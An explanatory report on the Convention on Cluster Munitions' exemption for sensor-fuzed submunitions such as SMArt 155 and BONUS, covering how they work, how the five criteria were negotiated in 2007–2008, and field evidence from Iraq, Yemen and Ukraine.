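# The sensor-fuzed submunition exemption in the Convention on Cluster Munitions and its use as a precedent for limits on weapon autonomy

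## What does the exemption say, and which weapons pass it?

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosive weapons, called submunitions, over the ground. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (CCM), which 107 states adopted in Dublin in May 2008, bans these weapons, but Article 2(2)(c) excludes from the definition munitions that carry a small number of fairly heavy submunitions, provided that each can find a target on its own and disable itself if it finds none. Two artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS, qualify. After a gun crew fires one of these shells, its submunitions find and strike vehicles with no further human input, which is why the exemption has come up again in the debate over autonomous weapons.

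The case against cluster munitions rests on two harms, both described in *A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, GICHD, 2016). The first occurs during the attack. A salvo of twelve rockets from the American MLRS launcher can deliver 7,728 submunitions, and the area they cover may extend into places where civilians live, even when the rockets arrive on target. The second comes afterwards, from submunitions that fail to explode. These are small and often have sensitive fuzes, and children pick them up. In Laos, American aircraft dropped an estimated 260 million submunitions during the Indochina War. The national clearance programme assumes that 30 per cent failed, which would have left about 78 million in the ground. Unexploded submunitions were still causing casualties there some forty years later.

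The Convention opened for signature in Oslo in December 2008 and entered into force on 1 August 2010. In September 2026 the aid organisation Humanity & Inclusion counted 112 States Parties and 12 states that had signed without ratifying. The newest party is Vanuatu, which joined on 1 March 2026, according to PINA's *Vanuatu becomes 112th State party to Cluster Munitions Convention* (2026). Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) records that on 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to withdraw. The United States, Russia and Ukraine are outside the treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025). DanChurchAid lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users of cluster munitions in 2025 and the first half of 2026.

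### How a sensor-fuzed submunition works

Most submunitions fall and explode when they hit something. A sensor-fuzed submunition scans the ground with sensors as it falls. Its processor compares the readings with a target profile, which is a stored set of sensor conditions, and fires the warhead if they match, without a person checking the readings first.

*Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones 2021), a study for the consultancy Armament Research Services (ARES), describes how BONUS works. An ordinary 155-millimetre gun fires the unguided shell towards the target area. Between 800 and 2,200 metres above that area, two cylinders leave the base of the shell, slow down, and release the two submunitions. Each submunition unfolds asymmetric wings, which make it spin 15 times a second as it drops at 45 metres a second. SMArt and the American SADARM, a similar shell, use parachutes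 to slow their submunitions' descent. BONUS submunitions fall faster, which gives people on the ground less time to react and reduces the effect of wind.

The sensors point down at a slant, so they sweep a ring on the ground with each turn. The rings shrink as the submunition falls, forming a spiral that tightens towards the point directly below. From a height *h*, sensors tilted at an angle *θ* from the vertical sweep a circle of radius *h* tan *θ*. SADARM's sensors are tilted at 30 degrees, so the radius is a little under 0.6 times the height. The published search area for BONUS is about 32,000 square metres, a circle with a radius of roughly 100 metres, and the submunition covers it in less than four seconds. At the speeds just given, it turns fewer than 60 times and falls less than 180 metres in that time, or about three metres per turn.

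The Mk II version of BONUS detonates its warhead only if an object passes two tests. A laser scanner checks that the object is not too high, too low or too wide, and the object's infrared signal must fall within stored limits. The explosion folds a dish of tantalum, a dense metal, into a slug that travels at more than two kilometres a second and can pierce over 130 millimetres of armour from up to 200 metres away. The slug strikes from above, where vehicles usually have their thinnest armour.

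Each submunition can fire only once. If it detects no matching target within a set time, it destroys itself, and if it reaches the ground intact, the impact should also trigger self-destruction. If both mechanisms fail, the backup is a self-deactivating feature, generally a battery that starts to deliver power only after release and soon runs flat, so that the fuze can no longer fire the warhead. A flat battery lowers the chance that someone who disturbs the munition will set it off, but the explosive is still there, and GICHD cautions that the munition is not safe.

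### The text of Article 2

In the text the UK government presented to Parliament as *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010), Article 1 commits each State Party "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer cluster munitions, or to help anyone else do so. What these prohibitions cover depends on Article 2(2), which begins by defining a cluster munition broadly, as any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that weigh less than 20 kilograms each.

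A munition whose submunitions each weigh 20 kilograms or more falls outside the definition of a cluster munition. It therefore needs no exemption and does not have to meet the requirements for sensors, self-destruction or a limited number of submunitions.

Several kinds of munition that do fall under the broad definition then drop out again. Some are there because of what they release or what they are for: smoke, flares and chaff, electrical or electronic effects, air defence. Article 2(2)(c) is the only exclusion that turns on how an explosive submunition for use against ground targets works. It opens with a statement of purpose, "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions", and goes on to five criteria:

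1. The munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each of them weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

A munition must meet all five criteria to be exempt. A munition with nine submunitions that have excellent sensors but no self-deactivating feature is banned, and so is one with ten submunitions that meets every other criterion.

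The Convention defines a self-destruction mechanism as an automatic device, additional to the main fuze, that "secures the destruction" of the munition it is built into. Self-deactivation means that the munition becomes inoperable through the irreversible exhaustion of a component it needs, such as a battery. The exemption requires both to be electronic. Many submunitions self-destruct by means of a burning fuse lit during arming, and a munition that relied on this alone would not qualify.

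The wording on targets is looser. "Designed to" means that the criterion depends on how the weapon is built, regardless of what it hits in use. The "target object" does not have to be a tank, or even military. A submunition that fires at any large warm vehicle is "designed to detect and engage a single target object", just like one that can tell a tank from a bus.

The legal effect of the opening statement of purpose is less clear. It could only explain why the five criteria are there, or it could be a further condition, so that a munition that met all five but still had indiscriminate area effects would not be exempt. Jenzen-Jones turns the definition into a test of nine questions, none of which concerns purpose or actual effects, so under this test the opening words only explain the criteria. This reading is easier to apply because every question can be answered from a specification sheet.

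A munition that passes is not a cluster munition in the Convention's sense, and the consequences go beyond permission to fire it. A State Party has eight years to destroy its stock of cluster munitions, but this duty does not reach BONUS or SMArt shells. Nor, on a literal reading, does the duty to clear unexploded submunitions within ten years, because the treaty defines these as submunitions that came from a cluster munition. (Taken that literally, the definitions also run in a circle: the five criteria concern "explosive submunitions", which are by definition things that a cluster munition releases, and an exempt shell is not one. The sense is plain enough that nobody need be troubled by it.)

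### The test on real weapons

Few weapons qualify. GICHD gives BONUS and SMArt 155 as its examples of permitted munitions and considers sensor-fuzed submunitions the only explosive type capable of complying. Jenzen-Jones applied the nine questions to five munitions and commented on a sixth, with these results:

| Munition | Submunitions | Weight of each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMArt 155 (Germany), artillery shell | 2 | 6–7 kg | Exempt |
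| BONUS (Sweden and France), artillery shell | 2 | 6.5 kg | Exempt |
| M898 SADARM (United States), artillery shell | 2 | 13.6 kg | Exempt |
| CBU-105 (United States), guided bomb | 40 | 3.4 kg | Banned, on number and weight |
| RBK-500 SPBE-D (Russia), bomb | 15 | about 17.3 kg | Banned, on number |
| 9M55K1 (Russia), rocket with SPBE-D submunitions | 5 | about 17.3 kg | Exempt, if the submunitions self-deactivate |

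All three shells pass. A 155-millimetre shell has room for only two submunitions of this kind, far below the limit of ten, and all three designs have the electronic devices that the criteria require. SMArt has a pyrotechnic self-destruction device as well as an electronic one. In 2021 Australia, Germany, Greece and Switzerland had SMArt in service, while Finland, France, Norway, Sweden and the United States had BONUS. The US Army stopped buying SADARM in the 2000 fiscal year, mostly because of its cost and unreliable submunitions. The makers of SMArt have also fitted its submunitions to a guided rocket that carries four, also well below the limit.

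One number in the ARES study is wrong. The text puts the SMArt submunition at 6 to 7 kilograms, but the table of specifications has 36 to 37. Two submunitions of that weight would come to more than 70 kilograms, and the complete shell weighs 47.3. The smaller figure may not be exact either, given that SADARM's submunition is almost the same size and weighs about twice as much. For the legal result it makes no difference, since anything above four and below 20 kilograms meets the criterion. (At 36 kilograms SMArt would have escaped the ban anyway, by exceeding the 20-kilogram limit.)

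#### The CBU-105

The American bomb is harder to assess because it opens in two stages. It releases ten canisters, called BLU-108s, which descend by parachute. Near the ground, a rocket motor spins and lifts each canister, which then throws out four disc-shaped warheads known as skeets. Each skeet has its own infrared and laser sensors and searches its own patch of ground. The bomb therefore carries 40 skeets of 3.4 kilograms each, which is too many, and each is too light, to qualify for the exemption.

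Textron, the manufacturer, does not regard the skeets as submunitions. If the bomb's only submunitions were its ten BLU-108 canisters, the CBU-105 would fall outside the definition of a cluster munition, because each canister weighs 29 kilograms and the definition covers only submunitions under 20 kilograms. The five criteria would then not apply, though the bomb would still fail the first, which requires fewer than ten submunitions. This is easy to miss in Jenzen-Jones's test because the 20-kilogram limit, which comes first in the treaty, appears only in the sixth question, after the one about number.

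It therefore matters which objects count as submunitions, and Jenzen-Jones makes the stronger case, for counting the skeets rather than the canisters. The Convention defines an explosive submunition as one that a cluster munition releases and that is designed to function by detonating an explosive charge. A skeet plainly fits. The canister's only explosives, apart from those in its skeets, are the bolts that release them, which the definition was hardly meant to cover. The canister is better understood as a small cluster munition. Dropped singly from an aircraft, as some American proposals envisaged, it would meet the limit on number with its four skeets but still fail because they are too light. It would pass if each skeet weighed just over four kilograms.

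It is also unclear whether the skeet meets the criterion that a submunition be designed to engage a single target object. Its copper liner has sixteen smaller dents around the main penetrator, each of which forms a separate slug intended to widen the lethal area against people and unarmoured vehicles near the target. Jenzen-Jones still counts the skeet as designed to engage a single target object, but acknowledges in a footnote that it may hit several. This does not affect whether the CBU-105 is exempt. It would matter for a heavier submunition with the same kind of warhead, which could meet the criterion by detecting one object even though its fragments were meant to hit anything nearby.

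#### The SPBE-D, in a bomb and in a rocket

Russia's RBK-500 SPBE-D bomb holds fifteen sensor-fuzed submunitions of about 17.3 kilograms each. They descend by parachute and sweep the ground with infrared sensors, much as the Western designs do, but the bomb fails the exemption because it holds too many of them.

The 9M55K1, a 300-millimetre rocket fired from the Smerch multiple launcher, carries five of the same submunition, the SPBE-D. Jenzen-Jones concludes that the rocket would not be a cluster munition under the Convention. It meets the criteria on number, weight and targeting, but it is unclear whether it meets the fifth, which requires an electronic self-deactivating feature. In his assessment of the bomb, Jenzen-Jones writes that later submunitions in the series have such features but adds that this is unconfirmed, and he reports one from the developer's own description only for the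 newer SPBE-K. His summary table omits this qualification and gives a plain yes. The omission doesn't change the result for the bomb, which fails anyway because it carries fifteen submunitions. But the rocket is banned if the SPBE-D lacks the feature, so his verdict is best read as conditional, like the one he gives on a Chinese artillery shell with two sensor-fuzed submunitions, which he thinks would most likely be permitted "assuming" that they self-deactivate.

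The exemption therefore applies to the whole munition, so the same submunition can be lawful in one munition and banned in another. Jenzen-Jones gives the example of an aerial bomb carrying ten BONUS submunitions, which would be a cluster munition even though each submunition would search and fire exactly as it does from a shell. Five BONUS shells fired at the same spot also release ten submunitions, but this is lawful under the Convention because the limit applies to each munition and not to how many a battery may fire. The Convention also has no criterion for how accurately the carrier arrives. The CBU-105, which has a guidance kit that corrects for wind, is the most precisely delivered of the five weapons in the main assessment but is banned, while the three exempt shells are unguided.

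## How did the exemption get into the treaty?

In Oslo on 23 February 2007, 46 states committed to conclude, by the end of 2008, a treaty banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The phrase, which they left undefined, could cover every weapon that scatters explosive submunitions or only the old and unreliable types, and the states spent much of the next fifteen months arguing over which weapons to ban.

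Such talks usually took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose parties decide by consensus, so a few military powers can block a new rule. The fullest account of why the talks left the CCW is *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08* (Borrie, 2012). Borrie took part for the UN's disarmament research institute and conducted nearly 90 interviews. Israel had used cluster munitions on a large scale in southern Lebanon in summer 2006. That November, the CCW's parties still could not agree to negotiate rules on them, and Norway announced its own conference. The United States then reversed its position and called for negotiations in the CCW, which *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, by the British NGO Article 36, describes as a reaction to the Oslo Process. The one-page definition that CCW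 experts drafted in January 2008 had 40 square brackets and more than 50 possible readings, according to *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008). The CCW talks ended without a result in 2011.

### Ban first, exclude afterwards

Seven states steered the Oslo Process: Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru. Don MacKay, a New Zealand ambassador, led the work on the definition. The states could either ban only the kinds of cluster munitions they considered unacceptable, or ban everything that releases explosive submunitions and then consider requests to exclude particular weapons. Under the second approach, any weapon they could not agree to exclude would stay banned.

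The draft for the Lima meeting of May 2007 defined cluster munitions very broadly and excluded essentially only certain weapons whose submunitions had sophisticated sensor fuzes. It therefore contained an exclusion for weapons like BONUS and SMArt a year before negotiators settled the limits on number and weight. But the draft still tied the ban to unacceptable harm, and states with stockpiles took this to mean that the treaty would ban only some cluster munitions.

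The Cluster Munition Coalition (CMC), an alliance of NGOs founded in 2003, wanted to rule that reading out. Its October 2007 definition made no exception for self-destruct devices, low failure rates, small numbers or sensor fuzes. That month the CMC's coordinator, Thomas Nash, wrote to the seven states with help from Richard Moyes of the NGO Landmine Action. They argued that if the treaty began from a general ban, anyone who wanted an exception would have to produce better evidence for it. MacKay came to the same view for a more practical reason. He told Borrie it was easier to structure the discussion "in terms of what's out and what's in", and added that the NGOs needed a text they could present as a total ban.

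The draft for the Vienna meeting in December 2007 followed this plan. It dropped the words on unacceptable harm, banned every munition designed to release explosive submunitions, and left three lettered blanks for exclusions from the definition of a cluster munition. It also dropped the Lima exclusion for sensor fuzes, so supporters of that exclusion had to argue for it again. In Vienna, the delegates found uncontroversial exclusions for two of the blanks, such as flares and smoke, which left paragraph 2(c) as the only place to exclude an explosive submunition.

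Although no rule required it, in practice this put the burden of proof on those who wanted an exclusion, partly because of the procedure. Under the rules in the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document* (2008), this draft was the "basic proposal" for the final negotiation, and a decision of substance would need two-thirds of the votes if consensus failed. The roughly fifteen states most interested in exclusions could not have carried one alone. But the blank space was part of the draft, so the eight states that wanted no paragraph 2(c) at all, including Mexico, Lebanon and Costa Rica, had to propose an amendment to delete it.

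### Failure rates and self-destruct devices

The fifteen or so states that sought exclusions called themselves "like-minded". Most were military allies of the United States. Denmark, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were the most active. Finland and Japan hoped to keep most of their stocks, while Australia and Canada had no stocks. Borrie writes that the group feared the treaty would ban sensor-fuzed weapons they owned or wanted to buy, and that it would hamper joint operations with American forces.

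Several states first argued that the test should be accuracy and reliability, so that a submunition with a low enough failure rate would be lawful. At the Vienna talks, France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom cited the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had called for an end to "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions. The ICRC objected that it had been describing the faults of nearly all existing cluster munitions, not setting a standard that some might meet.

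Norwegian People's Aid, the Norwegian military's research establishment and Colin King, a British bomb-disposal expert, presented a study that damaged their case more than the ICRC's rebuke had. The study compared what the M-85, an Israeli submunition with a self-destruct device, had left behind in southern Lebanon with Norwegian tests of almost identical submunitions. Supporters of a reliability test spoke of a failure rate of one per cent, but the study found a rate of about ten per cent. This weakened the case for a permitted failure rate, because test results were a poor guide to what happened in war. It also weakened the case for exempting submunitions solely because they had self-destruct devices, since the M-85 had one. Norway later recalled, in a statement on compliance, that states had discussed failure rates at length and rejected them "for a number of good reasons".

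The United Kingdom, Slovakia and Switzerland kept asking for a self-destruct exception until the Dublin conference, though few delegations took it seriously by the end of the Wellington meeting in February 2008. All three had weapons with self-destructing submunitions in stock. The British also had a helicopter rocket with M-73 submunitions, so an exception for "direct fire" would have been useful to them.

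That left sensor-fuzed weapons as the main open question. Norway wanted to exclude them from the ban because, in its view, their effects were different from those of cluster munitions. Austria was moving towards a ban without exceptions, as were most African, Latin American and Caribbean states, which the organisers privately called "teetotal". Few of those states could have afforded sensor-fuzed weapons.

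Nobody tested sensor-fuzed weapons the way the M-85 had been tested, and the case for them rested on how they were designed to work. When the definition was debated in Dublin on 26 May, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Jamaica, Laos and Venezuela all asked for proof that weapons meeting the criteria would not harm civilians. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) contains no reply with data from the field. Two days later the conference president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh of Ireland, told delegates that the definition would prohibit every cluster munition ever used in armed conflict. If he was right, the exempted weapons had no history of use to examine.

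### How the criteria took shape in Dublin

The final negotiation opened in Dublin on 19 May 2008. Ten states, including the United Kingdom, listed possible grounds for exclusion in the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Comments by Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands* (2008). They named sensor fuzes, fail-safe systems, limits on number, direct fire, failure rates and accurate delivery, "either individually or in some combination". The main question was whether a weapon would need only one of these or several. If a self-destruct device alone had been enough, the M-85 would have been exempt.

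Germany, which makes SMArt, had already combined some of them. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Proposal by Germany for the amendment of Article 2* (2008) would have excluded munitions with fewer than "[x]" submunitions, each designed to engage a point target and equipped to destroy and deactivate itself. The text that MacKay handed to the president on 22 May was close to this, with the blank filled in and an explicit requirement that a munition have all the characteristics. It changed in several places over the following week:

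| | MacKay's text, 22 May | Treaty as adopted, 30 May |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words | Characteristics that "minimise its area effect" and the risk of contamination | "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects" and the risks from unexploded submunitions |
| Number | Fewer than 10 | Fewer than ten |
| Weight | No criterion | More than four kilograms each |
| Target | "locate and engage a point target within a pre-defined area" | "detect and engage a single target object" |
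| Self-destruction | Electronic mechanism | Electronic mechanism |
| Self-deactivation | Electronic fuse | Electronic feature |

Borrie's two accounts and the conference papers don't explain why the limit is ten. Spain called the number arbitrary, Slovakia called it subjective, and Chile had doubts about using numbers at all. BONUS and SMArt shells carry two submunitions each, so a limit of three would have suited the states that own them just as well.

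Norway proposed the weight criterion, with both a minimum and a maximum, and had support from the CMC and France. France cared about the maximum because it wanted to keep APACHE, a runway-attack weapon with heavy submunitions. MacKay left weight out of his text because some delegations seemed unsure what it was for, so Norway proposed it again in the second week with an explanatory note. By then the ICRC had come to support the criterion, reasoning that a minimum weight would stop states from getting round the limit on numbers. Finland disliked both weight limits because it thought they ignored future technology. The adopted treaty included the 20-kilogram maximum in its general definition.

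The minimum weight was one of the last things settled. Late on 27 May, after more than 30 private meetings with delegations, O'Ceallaigh and his team compared notes and decided on four kilograms. Borrie reports the decision but gives no reason for it. The figure excludes the CBU-105's skeets from the exemption but not the heavier submunitions of the European shells, though this may be a coincidence.

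States had a narrower disagreement over the electronic devices. Slovakia, which made a submunition with a mechanical self-destruct device, complained that the word "electronic" was too selective. Spain made a late, unsuccessful attempt to have its cluster munitions with electronic fail-safe devices excluded. On 22 May Norway had suggested stricter definitions in the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Proposal by Norway for the amendment of Article 2* (2008), under which self-destruction would leave no unexploded objects behind and self-deactivation would make a dud "safe to handle". The treaty requires only that the munition become inoperable.

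The opening words were a response to those who wanted the exclusion to depend on effects, chiefly Austria and the CMC. Germany was uneasy with MacKay's version because it thought the purpose was to ban weapons aimed at areas and allow weapons aimed at points, and that a bare reference to "area effect" blurred this. The adopted version refers to "indiscriminate" area effects. The CMC's negotiators told their own campaigners that a weapon that met every criterion could still be illegal if it had the effects named in the opening words. This is only weak support for reading those words as a further condition, because the CMC was an observer and had unhappy members to reassure. The British delegation wanted precise criteria so that states would not have to judge each weapon for themselves. No state took up the CMC's reading when the coalition repeated a version of it in the closing debate.

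### What each side gave up

Most states in Dublin would have preferred no exclusion for explosive submunitions. MacKay weakened this preference by repeatedly discussing the proposals in open meetings, with NGOs present, while assuring the "teetotal" states that discussing an exclusion did not mean accepting it. "The more you discussed", he said afterwards, the more they had to accept that they would not get their definition. Lebanon had co-sponsored the proposal to delete 2(c), but said on 26 May that this was "not a red line" and that it hoped for similar flexibility from others.

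These states also gave way on Article 21, which lets parties take part in military operations alongside states outside the treaty. In return they got strong duties on clearance and victim assistance, and no transition period. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Proposal by Germany for the amendment of Article 18* (2008) would have let states keep using a few types of cluster munition for some years. Nearly 60 speakers opposed a transition period, and O'Ceallaigh left it out.

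States with stockpiles had to give up more than most had expected at Oslo. France withdrew its M26 rockets, which made up more than 80 per cent of its stock, and on 28 May the United Kingdom gave up all its cluster munitions. Sweden had to give up the BK-90 and Spain the MAT-120. States that owned sensor-fuzed shells kept them, which is why Argentina and Venezuela complained that the text favoured particular technologies.

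The CMC was divided over the exemption. A banner in its Dublin headquarters read "NO exceptions, NO delays and NO loopholes", and many of its campaigners had spent months persuading governments to take that position. In the negotiating room, Moyes was arguing that a cluster munition is a weapon that spreads explosive force across an area. This argument counted against self-destruct and direct-fire exceptions but could still permit weapons like SMArt. The negotiators thought the emerging text was better than they had dared to hope. Some campaigners thought they had given too much away, and after an angry meeting Nash announced that the CMC would "fully support" deleting 2(c). The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Sixteenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) shows that by 28 May the coalition was praising a treaty that banned all cluster munitions, which is true if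 one accepts that the exempt weapons are not cluster munitions. Jamaica still thought 2(c) should not be there, and Austria wanted later meetings to check whether the approach was working, but neither blocked the text. The conference agreed to it that evening and adopted it on 30 May.

### A weapon that finds its own target

The criterion on targets lost its limit on area during the negotiations. MacKay's text required a submunition to engage its target "within a pre-defined area". On 26 May Spain asked for a definition of that phrase, to prevent indiscriminate use against non-military targets, and Morocco found "point target" too vague. Jim Burke, an Irish officer who handled the other definitions, suggested that delegates either define "point target" by adding "on a single object" to a NATO definition or reword the criterion, which he said would improve it without altering its substance.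 The adopted text has a "single target object" and no area. A pre-defined area would have tied the search to a place chosen beforehand, and nothing in the final criterion does so. No reason for the change appears in Borrie's account or in the Committee's records of 26 and 28 May. If it was part of Burke's rewording, the negotiators saw it as a change of wording only.

About forty states spoke on the definition on 26 May, and the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's record shows none of them objecting to a weapon that selects its own target. They worried about arbitrary numbers, vague terms, a lack of proof, loopholes for future weapons and favouring one technology. The opening debate was similar. According to the conference's *Summary Record of First Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008), the CMC criticised the term "sensor-fusing" as unclear, and Indonesia warned against exempting technologies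 whose effects in the field nobody could yet assess.

When speakers did mention a weapon's ability to find a target, they treated it as a merit. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies suggested "point target discrimination" as a standard of performance. The United Kingdom wanted exempt weapons to meet conditions based on "point target or internal guidance capabilities". Moyes's argument led the same way, since a submunition that picks out one vehicle spreads less explosive force than dozens that go off wherever they land. (He and Nash later took up autonomous weapons at Article 36.)

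Delegates knew what these weapons did, because "detect and engage" is in the criterion they adopted. They accepted sensors as a way to limit area effects, alongside devices to deal with duds. There is no sign that they considered the separate question of whether a machine should choose what to strike. Someone may have raised it in MacKay's informal consultations, where much of the bargaining took place, but the conference published no summaries of those meetings. Borrie, who kept his own notes and interviewed several of the negotiators, mentions no objection on this point in his account of the talks on definition.

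## Do the five criteria prevent the harms they name?

Delegates in Dublin had very little field evidence that the five criteria would prevent the two harms named at the start of the exemption: indiscriminate area effects and the risks from unexploded submunitions. More evidence has emerged since, though much of it concerns a bomb that the Convention bans.

### Number and weight

Rae McGrath, founder of the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group, argued in a 2009 advice paper on SMArt 155 that nobody can show that the limits on number and weight prevent area effects or reduce the risk from unexploded submunitions. Jenzen-Jones, who quotes the paper, attributes the lower risk to the electronic devices instead.

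The exact figures are hard to defend. *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation (Groves and Bromund 2011), argues that there is no logical reason to permit nine submunitions and ban ten. That objection applies to any numerical limit, though, and a limit of eight or twelve would have had much the same effect.

A limit of about that size reduces the danger. The number of unexploded submunitions an attack leaves behind is the number released multiplied by the failure rate. Twelve MLRS rockets release 7,728 submunitions, so a failure rate of ten per cent would leave about 770 on the ground. Twelve rockets carrying nine submunitions each would release 108 and, at the same rate, leave about eleven. The limit therefore helps even if the electronic devices work no better than the M-85's did in Lebanon. McGrath is right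 that the limits on number and weight do not make any single submunition safer.

The two limits also restrict future designs. At the Wellington meeting, Colin King warned that a broad exclusion would let states build sensor-fuzed weapons with far more submunitions and lower accuracy and reliability, according to a statement by Human Rights Watch (2008). Under the adopted text, a bomb carrying dozens of small, cheap sensor-fuzed submunitions is not exempt, but an exempt weapon could still be inaccurate or unreliable.

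Price also limits how many of these weapons armies use, although the Convention does not mention it. In April 2018 the US Army awarded a $71 million contract for 1,250 BONUS shells, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, which comes to about $57,000 each. Few armies will fire many shells at that price, but the price depends on the market and could change.

The limit on the number of submunitions applies to each munition, so it is weakest when many shells are fired together. EDR Magazine's *SMArt is back!*, which sets out the makers' case, reports an estimate by the German Army's artillery school that attacking 18 enemy guns in four groups would take just under 150 SMArt shells, or up to 300 submunitions. Each submunition searches about 35,000 square metres, so together they would search about ten square kilometres if their search areas did not overlap.

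Whether such an attack has an area effect depends on whether the term covers the ground the submunitions search or only what they strike. Three hundred sensor-fuzed submunitions can aim at no more than 300 objects, while ordinary submunitions explode wherever they land. If area effects mean explosive force spread over the ground, as Moyes argued in Dublin, the exemption prevents much of the harm. But a driver anywhere in those ten square kilometres is still within reach of the sensors.

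Doing without sensor-fuzed weapons may be worse, since the artillery school estimated that the same mission would take more than 20,000 conventional shells. FFI, the Norwegian military's research establishment, also concluded in 2007 that a mixture of ordinary high-explosive munitions and sensor-fuzed warheads would be far better than cluster weapons. Jenzen-Jones uses this comparison to argue that an army limited to nine submunitions per munition may have to fire more munitions, each of which is another chance to miss or make a mistake.

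A count is also easier to check than a failure rate, which depends on who does the testing and where.

### Failures on the range and in war

The makers' figures for SMArt show a low dud rate. EDR Magazine reports that Germany and Switzerland fired 331 shells between 1999 and 2012, not counting those used for qualification, with a dud rate below 0.6 per cent. If that rate counts submunitions, at most three of the 662 submunitions failed. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could be up to about 1.3 per cent, which is still low. But the Lebanon study had already shown that the dud rate in combat can be far higher than a claimed one per cent.

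#### The CBU-105 in Yemen

The most detailed field evidence concerns the banned CBU-105, so it is only indirect evidence about SMArt and BONUS. Despite the ban, it is useful evidence about unexploded submunitions, because each CBU-105 skeet meets the fourth and fifth criteria by having electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation.

Textron claimed a reliability of at least 99 per cent after more than 625 tests. Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2016) documents at least three attacks in 2015 and 2016 that left canisters on the ground with skeets still attached. At a cement factory's quarry in Amran, workers photographed nine unexploded skeets: four attached to one canister, two to each of two others, and one loose. One bomb carries 40 skeets.

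Part of the gap comes from how failure is defined. The American export rule quoted by Human Rights Watch covers submunitions that remain unexploded "after arming", and the Pentagon's 2017 policy counts only those that fail "once properly dispensed". A skeet cannot arm until its canister has spun up and released it, so the eight skeets still attached at Amran would not count as failures. The CBU-105 could meet the standard and still leave unexploded skeets in a quarry where people work.

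Bomb-disposal specialists told Jenzen-Jones that unexploded skeets are far safer than other submunitions. But the skeets still contain explosive, and their self-destruction devices had not destroyed them. BONUS and SMArt have no rocket-powered canister, but their submunitions also must leave the shell, slow down and unfold before they can search. A fault early in that sequence could leave a similar object on the ground.

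Self-destruction also carries a risk when it works, because the skeet explodes in the air. A skeet that finds no target destroys itself after eight seconds or at a height of about 15 metres. Jenzen-Jones asks whether the warhead then forms its armour-piercing slug as usual, and what happens if it is pointing away from the target area, but he does not have an answer.

#### SADARM in Iraq

SADARM provides direct evidence on whether the criteria prevent harm, because it meets all five and American gunners fired it in Iraq in 2003. O'Ceallaigh's assurance that the definition covered every cluster munition ever used in war was therefore wrong. Human Rights Watch had made a similar mistake in Wellington when it said that only one type of sensor-fuzed weapon had been used in combat. Both the CBU-105 and SADARM had been used in Iraq, and Human Rights Watch's own report on that war had recorded SADARM's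 first use in combat.

Colonel Thomas Torrance and Lieutenant Colonel Noel Nicolle reported in Field Artillery (2003), a US Army journal, that their division fired 108 SADARM shells and recorded 48 destroyed vehicles, or one for every four or five submunitions. Crews usually fired two to four shells at stationary targets, and commanders began to ask for SADARM instead of massed artillery. Wind and temperature inversions limited its use.

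These figures measure military success and come from the unit that fired the shells. They do not show what happened to the other submunitions, at least 168 if each vehicle took one hit. Some may have missed, hit vehicles that were already wrecked, or self-destructed as intended. At least one failed, as shown in a photograph by Peter Bouckaert of Human Rights Watch that Jenzen-Jones reproduces. One photograph cannot establish a failure rate, but the US Army had already stopped buying SADARM, partly because its submunitions were unreliable.

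Duds that are less likely to explode when picked up are also easier for armed groups to collect for the explosive inside. Jenzen-Jones reports that Jabhat al-Nusra, an armed group in Syria, issued video guidance on the value of reusing submunitions, including Russian SPBE ones that had failed to function.

#### SMArt and BONUS in Ukraine

In 2021 Jenzen-Jones wrote that neither SMArt nor BONUS had been used in combat. KNDS's *155mm Bonus*, a manufacturer's page, describes BONUS as combat-proven by the French Army but gives no date. The war in Ukraine has since supplied much clearer evidence of use:

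- Mezha's *SMArt 155 or 155 BONUS* (2022) discusses early footage of a strike from that July but could not establish which of the two shells it showed.
- Ukraine's 43rd Artillery Brigade fired SMArt near Soledar, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian artillerymen use SMArt 155 rounds in Soledar area*.
- In July 2024 both submunitions from one BONUS shell hit the turret roof of a Russian T-90M tank, as Militarnyi's *Ukrainian troops destroyed the T-90M with a BONUS round* describes.
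- A Ukrainian team dropped a BONUS shell from a heavy drone onto a Buk air-defence system, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Starts Using Swedish 155 BONUS Smart Shells via UAVs*.

This is good evidence that the shells can work as designed in battle. It is almost no help in estimating how often they fail, because the side that fired them chose which footage to release. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many shells were fired and searching the ground afterwards. That search will be difficult in a country where armies have also used older cluster munitions. The mixture also matters for civilians, because experts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2017) believe that using unreliable submunitions in the same area cancels the advantage of "smart" ones.

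### Which vehicles the sensors accept

A submunition can work as designed and still hit a civilian bus. The Oxford commentary on the Convention, edited by Gro Nystuen and Stuart Casey-Maslen (2010), points out that these weapons match heat and shape and do not tell military objects from civilian ones. King had noted in Wellington that the "point target" could easily be a civilian vehicle. Jenzen-Jones thinks recent models are better at telling military from civilian objects but accepts that older ones still in service can do so only to a limited extent.

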